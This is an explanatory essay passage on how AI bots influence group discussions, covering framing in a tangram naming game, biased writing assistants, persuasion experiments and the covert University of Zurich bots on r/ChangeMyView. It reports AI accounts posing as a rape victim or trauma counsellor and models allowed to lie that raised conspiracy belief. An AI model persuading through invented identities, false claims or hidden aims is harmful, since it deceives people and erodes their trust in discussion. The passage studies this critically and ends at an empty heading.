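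Bans on AI-generated answers partly show what happens when people no longer have to compete with AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) examined bans on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Across all questions, answers did not change, but in communities outside science and technology where answers took longer to arrive after the ban, they became longer, more subjective and more social. Without competition from AI, people may have written more personal answers. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a ban reduced both participation and the quality of content, so removing AI doesn't reliably bring people back.

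## How a bot's wording and framing spread through a group

Suppose a town forum is debating whether to close a street to cars, and a bot asks, "How should we balance safety against the needs of local shops?" Supporters and opponents can both answer without changing their minds, but anyone who answers the question as asked has accepted that the closure would hurt the shops. A shopkeeper who expects more customers on a car-free street has to dispute the question first, and a resident worried about disabled parking may find that nobody discusses it.

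Framing is the choice of words, categories and questions people use to discuss an issue. It differs from persuasion, which changes people's opinions. A group can adopt a bot's framing without changing its opinions, so a survey of opinions before and after a discussion may not detect this. Framing also differs from supplying arguments, as ArgumentBot did, because people can restate a bot's argument in their own terms.

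### Describing a shape together

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how wording spreads when bots join a group as ordinary members. Each group had 24 members. Some were people from Chinese universities, and the rest were bots that all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The game worked like this:

1. The software paired members at random.
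2. Both members of a pair looked at the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces, and each wrote one English sentence describing it.
3. Each then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores.
4. Everyone got a new partner and described the same figure again, for 40 rounds in total.

People knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many bots there were. Nobody addressed the whole group, so a description could spread only from pair to pair. The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between all members' descriptions in the last round.

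| Share of bots | People | Bots | Final agreement | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | Bots (not significant) |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | People |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | People |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | People |

Chen and colleagues see three regimes, depending on the share of bots in the group. When only a few members were bots, the bots adapted to the people, and the group agreed slightly more than the all-human group did. When a third or a half were bots, people moved towards the bots' descriptions, but the two still described things differently, and agreement fell. When three-quarters were bots, agreement recovered, but it centred on the bots' descriptions.

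However, each row of the table describes only one group. The statistical tests treat its members as separate cases, but members copy one another, so one early description that caught on could change the whole group's score. The fall in the middle has the best support, because two more groups with eight bots, which the researchers ran to test the bots' behaviour, also agreed poorly. The small gain with three bots could easily be ordinary variation between groups.

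The score for the group with 18 bots is also hard to interpret by itself. In that group, 55% of possible pairs are two bots and only 5% are two people, so the group could score well just because the bots agreed with one another. The descriptions are better evidence that the people had joined in.

### From "rabbit" to "triangle"

The group with three bots ended up describing the figure as an animal, using words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 bots used words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A language model rated the descriptions from the last five rounds, from 0 to 1, on how far they compared the figure to something real. The average was 0.80 with three bots and 0.05 with 18. The averages for describing an action, such as sitting, were 0.39 and zero. The group with 18 bots also had six people in it, so the average of zero means that the people had stopped describing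 actions too.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different model, GPT-5, in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026). In their game, one partner describes one of ten tangrams and the other tries to pick it out. Pairs of people relied on comparisons such as "the ice skater" in 68% of their descriptions, compared with 5% for pairs of bots.

Bots can supply the words of a description without supplying its main idea. For each word that lasted to the end of the game, Chen and colleagues checked who had used it in the first three rounds after it appeared. They then calculated the bots' contribution to the final vocabulary, adjusted for the number of bots, so that a score of 50% would mean the average bot contributed as much as the average person. In the group that was one-third bots, they report a score of 60.7%, which means the average bot contributed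 about one and a half times as much as the average person. They did the same for clusters of descriptions with similar content. There the bots' score works out at about 36%, so the average person still contributed more of the ideas than the average bot. In the group with 18 bots, the bots' score for clusters was 100%.

Chen and colleagues consider the geometric descriptions worse because they are less concrete and would be harder for new members to learn. This is plausible, since earlier research with people found that short names for a whole figure are more efficient than lists of its parts. However, no new members joined these groups, so the experiment didn't test whether the geometric descriptions are harder to learn.

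### Why people moved towards the bots

Part of the explanation is that the bots' descriptions were far more similar to one another than the people's were, even before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, as one would expect from copies of one model. Someone who met three bots in a row would have read nearly the same sentence three times, while three people might have described a rabbit, a dancer and a boat. The bots also took on less of their partners' wording than people did in the first 20 rounds.

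To test this explanation, the researchers ran three more groups with 16 people and eight bots, changing only how the bots behaved. They calculated the ratio of the bots' influence on ideas to their influence on words, which was 0.60 in the original group.

- **Stubborn bots**, with instructions to keep their own wording, lowered agreement by a further 10%. The ratio rose to 1.30.
- **Accommodating bots**, with instructions to imitate their partners, made no significant difference to agreement. The ratio fell to 0.34.
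- **Weaker bots**, which ran on a smaller version of the model, brought agreement up to 0.725. The ratio fell to 0.46.

Stubbornness seems to have helped the bots' ideas survive but made it harder for the group to agree. The ratio is hard to interpret as a measure of influence because it can rise when bots supply either more ideas or fewer words.

The result for weaker bots is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small model couldn't keep its wording consistent, which left people free to agree with one another. But more than half of the possible pairs in that group included a bot, so agreement probably wouldn't have been so high unless the weaker bots' descriptions had also come close to the people's.

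### Resistance and yielding

After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI, after adjustment for how similar the description was to their own and to the rest of the group's. They were more willing to adopt descriptions that resembled what most of the group was writing.

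In the group with 18 bots, this reluctance reversed. Yet people there agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three bots did.

Chen and colleagues describe this as resistance that gradually yields to pressure to conform. But they compared different groups at the end of the game rather than tracking the same people's willingness over time. The evidence of yielding also comes from only six people. Pressure to conform may not be the right explanation, because people in that group earned money by matching their partners, and each partner had a 78% chance of being a bot. Writing "triangle" was the best way to get paid, even for someone who still thought the figure looked like a rabbit.

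### How far the game resembles a debate

The main reason to be careful about applying these results to a debate about values is that the players were paid to match. In a naming game, where players try to settle on a common label, any label works as long as everyone uses it, and nobody loses much by giving up "rabbit". People who disagree about euthanasia aren't trying to match one another. Each side may refuse to use the other's term, "assisted dying" or "assisted suicide", because both terms imply a moral judgment.

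The game is a better model of how people come to share words that nobody proposed to the whole group, but its thresholds may not hold elsewhere. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reviews research on the share of committed members needed to overturn an established convention. That share was 25% in experiments with people, but between 2% and 67% in groups of AI agents, depending on the model. Who talks to whom also matters. Chen and colleagues paired everyone at random, whereas on a forum a few popular comments may reach nearly all the members.

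A bot's wording may also spread less easily when people need the words to complete a task. In the picture-matching game, Jones and colleagues found that pairs of one person and one bot chose the right figure about 70% of the time in the last ten rounds, compared with 93% for pairs of people. People often proposed short nicknames that the bots didn't take up. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use brief comparisons, as people do, its descriptions became about as short as people's, but the mixed pairs still chose correctly less often than pairs of people. Sharing a phrase isn't enough in this game if the partners see the figures differently, whereas in the game that Chen and colleagues used, a sentence only had to resemble the partner's.

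Bots don't always make people's language more alike, either. In the Thanksgiving experiment, students' posts became more varied in the threads with bots.

### Opinionated writing aids

AI wording can also enter a discussion through people who have used AI in private. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early study of opinionated writing aids, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 people in the US reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and always favoured one side.

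People with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had no assistant. Accepting suggestions to save time explains only part of the effect on people's writing. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

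A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested the idea on 2,582 people in two experiments. The assistant's suggestions changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. Those who accepted none of its suggestions also moved, so the suggestions can influence people who don't copy them. About three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

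In one example, a person typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. This suggestion also frames the death penalty as a constitutional question. Someone who deletes it and argues that executions are constitutional has still adopted that framing, and may never discuss deterrence or wrongful convictions. The survey asked only for people's positions, so it would not have detected this effect.

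### From a chatbot to the next conversation

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot and then to another person, which neither of the previous two studies did. In the experiment, 83 people spent five minutes discussing with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot always opposed the person, always agreed, or gave one argument for each side. People then discussed the same topic in a text chat with a human partner who worked for the researchers. The partner disagreed with everyone, using the same set of arguments, and gradually moved towards a consensus.

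| Chatbot | Changed their opinion | Turns agreeing with the human | Turns disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% | 31% | 14% |
| Balanced | 31% | 39% | 11% |
| Agreeing | 33% | 49% | 12% |

The researchers measured the change in opinion right after participants used the chatbot, before the human conversation began. The opposing chatbot changed significantly more opinions than the balanced one (*p* < 0.05), but this difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for comparing three chatbots.

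People who'd had the agreeing chatbot spoke to their human partner significantly differently from those who'd had the opposing one. Neither group differed significantly from people who'd had the balanced chatbot, so the agreeing chatbot may have made people more agreeable, the opposing one less agreeable, or both. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test treats 502 turns as independent although they came from only 83 people.

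The chatbots may also have affected what people noticed about their human partner. Among people who liked their partner, 68% of those with the opposing chatbot praised the partner's reasoning, while 53% of those with the agreeing chatbot mentioned the partner's personality, such as being friendly. These groups were small. A lasting change in how people judge a conversation would be a form of framing, even if their opinions on economic growth stayed the same.

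In ordinary private use, chatbots follow people's wording more than people follow theirs. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. In English, when ChatGPT had just used one of 100 common nouns, the user was on average 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use it in reply. When the user had just used one, ChatGPT was 44 points more likely to repeat it. In conversations between people, the increase was 10 to 13 points, so people seem to pick up words from a chatbot about as readily as from another person. Some of this repetition comes from staying on topic, but small grammatical words, which depend less on the topic, showed the same imbalance between users and ChatGPT.

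A small effect on each person could still add up when millions of people use the same few models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading text that AI had helped to write, so unscripted speech is a better test. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in most such words in unscripted speech but no significant rise in "delve", and could not firmly attribute the changes to AI. Using a word like "delve" more often also doesn't show that someone has adopted a new way of looking at an issue.

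### Bots that only summarise or ask questions

A bot that never gives an opinion can still steer a group. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, groups with either of the two bots gave less to the Global Fund for Women than groups without a bot. Testing nine charities against two bots meant 18 comparisons, any of which could have shown a shift by chance, but this shift (*p* < 0.001) remained significant after correcting for that.

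The researchers' explanation is that the bots repeated splits that members had proposed. This fits summaries better than questions, yet the questioning bot had the larger effect. Its requests for reasons may favour charities that are easy to defend in a five-minute chat over ones that people simply care about, even though the requests sound neutral. Testing this would require comparing bots that ask different questions about the same charities, which the experiment didn't do.

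Summaries can frame a discussion by leaving views out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from people in the US on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, and the order in which a model received the opinions affected the result. If a group treats such a summary as an accurate account of its discussion, people in the minority have to make their case again to have their views included.

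Encouraging a group to give every option equal attention is also a framing choice. When groups chose among three cities for a sporting event, the bot encouraged them to discuss all three. Alsobay and colleagues point out that this may be a poor use of limited time if one option is clearly worse and the group should drop it early.

### When a shared vocabulary helps

The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues shows how shared terms can help. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional", so groups mainly had to pool their facts and count those ratings. One message read, "What are y'all's exceptionals for A?" Everyone could understand this and answer from their own notes. Groups with the public bot made 35% fewer vague remarks, such as saying that a candidate had many exceptional qualities without naming any. They also revealed more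 of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without a bot.

The researchers had already decided what made a candidate the best in this task, so the word "exceptional" couldn't hide a choice about that. A real hiring committee has to make that choice itself. If a bot sums up the committee's discussion as "B has the most strengths", it has treated all strengths as equally important. Members could accept the summary without noticing that they disagree about how much teaching matters compared with research.

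More agreement isn't necessarily a good sign in such cases. Both bots in the hiring experiment led people to write nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, which was useful because there was a correct answer to agree on. In a debate about values, people may agree on a phrase that each of them understands differently. A group can check by asking members to write down, without using the phrase, what they have agreed to. In the debate about the street, supporters of "a balanced approach" might want anything from a full closure to a new speed limit.

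## What makes a bot too persuasive

A bot in the debate about the street could change how people vote as well as how they talk. That isn't necessarily a problem. If it correctly points out that fire engines use the street to reach the hospital, people who switch sides have learned something relevant.

A bot is too persuasive when people have good reason to object to its influence. It may move opinion further than its arguments justify, or argue faster than other members can answer. It may also influence people without their consent, because they don't know a program is trying to persuade them or never had a chance to refuse.

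### Telling the problems apart

A bot can have any one of these problems without the other two, as these examples from the street debate show.

| What the bot does | Goes beyond its reasons | Outpaces replies | Lacks consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled bot makes up a statistic about shop closures in a thread that stays open for a month | Yes | No | No |
| A labelled bot keeps posting 300 accurate words at a time in a ten-minute chat | No | Yes | No |
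| A bot posing as a resident posts one accurate, relevant fact in the month-long thread | No | No | Yes |
| A labelled bot posts the same fact there | No | No | No |

Experiments on conspiracy theories show how a bot can persuade people more than its reasons justify. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and they could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than people who heard the case against it. Participants could answer every message, so the main problem was the quality of the model's reasons.

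These experiments also suggest that researchers could measure unwarranted influence by removing a bot's false claims and seeing how persuasive it remains. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The test can miss arguments built on accurate claims, which "can still mislead by omission", as a researcher puts it in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

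In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy beliefs and changed minds with good reasons. Its effect was not detectably weaker when the researchers warned people that it would try to persuade them, and it kept most of its effect when its replies were about half as long. It became much less effective only when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A chatbot that announces its aim, keeps its replies short and argues from accurate evidence has none of the three problems.

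In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But a reader who meets 30 accurate claims in a few minutes doesn't have time to check them all, so speed can be a problem even when nobody is lying.

### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply leads them to reconsider or modify their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted AI-written replies as ordinary members. According to their anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the system handled each new post as follows:

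1. It skipped the post if answering it would take knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, which it balanced by topic and readability.
3. In every condition, language models wrote 16 draft replies.
4. Another language model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful or unethical content, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

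In the Generic condition, the models received only the post. In the Personalization condition, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the Community Aligned condition, the drafts came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

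| Condition | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among frequent commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 | 98th |
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 | 99th |
| Community Aligned | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 | 88th |
| Human comments | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | – |

Personalization did only slightly better than Generic, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment provides no evidence that profiling people helped the bots persuade them. Training on successful comments seems to have made the bots less persuasive.

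Some of the accounts invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later used a language model to label 1,532 of the bots' comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The model labelled 43% of them as claiming an identity in the first person, 65% as appealing to personal experience and only 4% as claiming formal training or expertise.

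A personal story is evidence only if it happened. Someone who changes their mind about abuse services because a bot posing as a trauma counsellor disagrees with them has been given a false reason, even if everything else in the comment is true. These comments were posted without consent, and they also tried to persuade people with more than valid reasons. It isn't clear how much the stories helped, because the released comments aren't labelled by condition and no condition required the bots to avoid such stories.

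### What the success rates can show

The success rates depend on which posts and comments the researchers counted. The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the rates in the table come from roughly 70 deltas. The reported totals for all the accounts' activity are higher, at 137 deltas on 1,783 comments.

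| Deltas | Counted against | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 | 478 posts that stayed up | 15% |
| About 70 | All 1,061 posts | 7% |
| 137 | All 1,783 comments | 8% |

The 15% figure measures the bots' success only on posts that were not deleted. It would overstate their success across all posts if people who deleted their posts were less likely to change their minds, for example because they had lost interest in the discussion.

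The 7% figure is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody awarded the bots a delta on any of the 583 missing posts. That assumption is probably too pessimistic. About half of the 137 deltas are not among the 70, and some of them may well have come from posts that later disappeared, though others could be second awards in the same thread.

The 8% figure is the share of all bot comments that earned a delta. It isn't comparable with the human rate of 3%, which counts only direct replies to the original post and credits them with any delta won later in the same branch. The bots posted about 1.7 comments for every post in the experiment, so many of the 1,783 comments were probably follow-ups or posted elsewhere. The released comments came from five forums, including r/ChangeMyView.

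All three figures are well above 3%, so the bots were probably more persuasive than the average human comment. The claim that they were three to six times as persuasive is less certain, because on the most pessimistic count they were about two and a half times as persuasive.

The random assignment only divided posts among the three kinds of bot, so the comparison with humans was also not randomized. People may write a comment quickly, whereas each bot comment was the best of 16 drafts. The ranking against individual members is a better guide because it included only people with at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the Generic and Personalization bots still outperformed about 98% of them. The researchers also report that the bots' early replies don't explain their success.

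A delta is an imperfect measure of persuasion. People award it in public, on a forum that values open-mindedness, and may do so for a small change to their view. Nobody followed up privately a month later to ask the posters what they thought.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. They objected that the team had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and had never asked permission. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it first, but that this team was "actively manipulating members" instead of just observing them.

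Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, also objected, calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The company banned the accounts and said it was sending the university and the researchers formal legal demands. 404 Media also published the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent".

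The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that the forum's members ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

The forum's purpose made the experiment less intrusive than it would have been in a support group, for example. But posters who asked strangers to challenge their opinions had not agreed to hear from invented people. They had good reason to think that a self-described survivor was speaking from experience, and the researchers let these comments through in their own review.

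The team could also have asked the moderators for permission first while keeping the experiment secret from posters, or recruited members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from AI. The moderators might have refused, but that would be a poor reason not to ask. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members.

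The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher. It declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, but the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

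Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the bots harmed the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are debating people. A covert bot can make people doubt the next stranger who describes a painful experience, even if it persuades nobody.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how speed contributes to persuasion comes from private conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched people in real time with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

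| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

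Before coaching, the debaters averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. At their pace, the debaters would need more than eight minutes to write a message that long.

Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write messages about as long as the coached debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over them fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

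A bot that writes briefly and at human speed could still have a large advantage over ordinary forum members in most discussions. In the experiment, the AI with these limits matched debaters who had spent about 16 paid hours on research and seven hours in practice conversations. Their 9.7 points were about twice what ordinary people achieved. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't show which limit mattered more.

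### Many claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it could make more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

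The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Each claim the debaters made seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose claims that answered the other person's doubts.

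In an earlier and larger set of experiments, arguments dense with information were also the most persuasive, but they tended to be less accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. A bot designed to persuade as much as possible may therefore post faster than people can reply and persuade them more than its reasons justify. Slowing it down would give people more time to check its claims but wouldn't make those claims more accurate.

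AI has only recently become more persuasive than people, so older results are a poor guide to current models. In earlier debates that mixed people with language-model agents, the people were more persuasive. A 2023 research review found AI about as persuasive as human communicators on average, and systems that predate today's models could not match the professional debaters they faced.

The effects of a single conversation also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Some of the AI's effect therefore lasted, but a forum poll taken straight after a bot's argument could greatly overstate the lasting change in opinion.

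### Why people argue less with an AI

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, on matters of opinion such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants thought they were chatting with either an AI or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's starting view.

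People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said this was because AI couldn't really hold an opinion or because its position was fixed in advance. People have less reason to argue back if they think they can't change the other side's mind.

The same model wrote the replies in both conditions, so better arguments from the AI can't explain the difference. It is less certain that arguing less made people change their minds. The experiments, as Tomaino describes them, varied what people believed about their partner, which then affected how much they argued. Some people may have trusted an AI more, which could have made them both argue less and change their minds more. A follow-up could ask everyone to write one objection to each message and check whether the difference disappears.

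Disclosure may not make a bot's influence harmless. A label gives people a chance to refuse, but it may also make those who stay less resistant. The label's wording may matter too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect, while a plain AI label did little.

It could also have mattered in the contest between AI and debaters. People in that experiment didn't know who their partner was, but they rated the AI as more humanlike when it wrote short messages slowly. Some may have guessed that the fast version was an AI and seen little point in arguing with it. If so, slowing it down reduced its advantage partly by making it seem more human.

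People in a group have another reason to answer a bot: other members are reading. Someone who doesn't expect to convince a program may still object to help a member who hasn't decided. In the ethics discussions with three students and three AI peers, the students said they found it easier to question the bots than one another. Asking a question isn't the same as defending an opinion, but the students' reports suggest that people don't simply go quiet around a known AI.

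### Eight weeks of covert argument

A bot that tries to persuade people without their consent may have very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

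The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer attitude scale, the open effect was about ten times as large as the covert one (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations).

The covert chatbot could address the policy only when it came up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The difference therefore compares occasional remarks with a whole conversation on the subject, and doesn't mean that people resist an argument when its purpose is hidden. Timing may also have helped the open conversation, since it came after the period of ordinary use and people had less time to forget it.

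Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. A forum bot is less limited in this way, because it can search for threads about a policy and post only where people have already chosen to discuss it. The r/ChangeMyView bots went further and replied to people who had asked for someone to change their minds.

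### Whether experiments overstate the danger

The main reason for alarm is the size of the effects in experiments. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The effect may grow as models gain computing power, since *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that every tenfold increase made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive.

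Talking to an AI also changed what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers, whose company had raised money for the same charity, raised them by about 7 pence. These are small sums. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers' conversations had a detectable effect on what they gave.

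In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that nothing on this scale has happened outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and did badly. Some campaigns also used AI to hold text conversations with voters, but in one campaign only 1.7% of the people targeted replied. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a substantial audience.

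The election result is weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements were also made with AI, whereas models have been most persuasive in conversation. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, before the models in the recent experiments existed. No report would include an operation that nobody has caught.

The reply rate is more informative. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1.7% reply. If conversations with those 1,700 people were as effective as the open conversation in the study by Velez and colleagues, about 360 people would change their answer, or less than 0.4% of everyone texted. The real number would probably be lower, since most people who replied to the campaign's texts didn't stay in the conversation long.

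*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the fact that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Simon reports its estimate that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much less dramatic than the results from people who were paid to sit through a conversation.

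Some of the disagreement is about whether persuasion by AI is bad at all. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that it is good, citing an experiment in which the models relied mostly on civility and evidence. But the researchers had told the models to argue respectfully, so the experiment shows how a model can persuade people, not how one will behave for a campaign that cares only about winning. Experiments that allowed models to lie are a better guide to that behavior.

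The evidence that people use AI to influence others is clearer than the evidence that it works. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to write in many languages. It points out that these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

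Forums fall between paid conversations and unwanted text messages in how much attention a bot can expect. Members are already reading about the subject, but they can scroll past a long comment or leave whenever they like.

### One listener or many

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one-on-one conversations. The r/ChangeMyView experiment is the main exception, but even there the deltas mostly measured the original poster's reaction.

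| Research | Setting | What people knew about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView | Public threads | Nothing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One-to-one | Not told whether their partner was AI |
| Velez and colleagues | One-to-one | Knew it was a chatbot, but the covert version hid its aim |
| Tomaino and Jung | One-to-one | Some thought it was AI and others thought it was a person |
| Costello and colleagues | One-to-one | Knew it was a chatbot |

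A bot could be less persuasive in a group than in a private conversation, because one well-informed member can correct a false claim for everyone. People talking to a bot alone have to spot the mistake themselves, and they seem to be bad at it. But a bot could also be more persuasive in a group, since its message reaches every member and those who agree may repeat it. Several bots that appear to agree could add pressure that one-to-one experiments can't measure.

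Speed is also likely to matter more in a live group chat than in a private one. Someone talking privately to an AI can take as long as they like to reply, but in a group, the others may be discussing something else by the time a member finds the flaw in one of a bot's claims and posts a correction.

Researchers could test which of these effects is stronger by recruiting groups who agree beforehand that a bot may argue for one side. Some groups would get the bot's arguments in short messages with pauses between them, and others would get the same arguments all at once. The researchers would ask members privately for their opinions before the chat, right after it and several months later to see whether having time to reply between messages makes a lasting difference.

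## Several bots that appear to agree

Suppose five members of the forum discussing the street say that closing it would just push traffic onto the next road. Someone who knows little about traffic could reasonably take this more seriously than a single comment, but only if the five reached their conclusions separately. If all five are copies of one language model, they are a single source, and their agreement is no more reason to believe the claim than one comment would be.

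### Why independence matters

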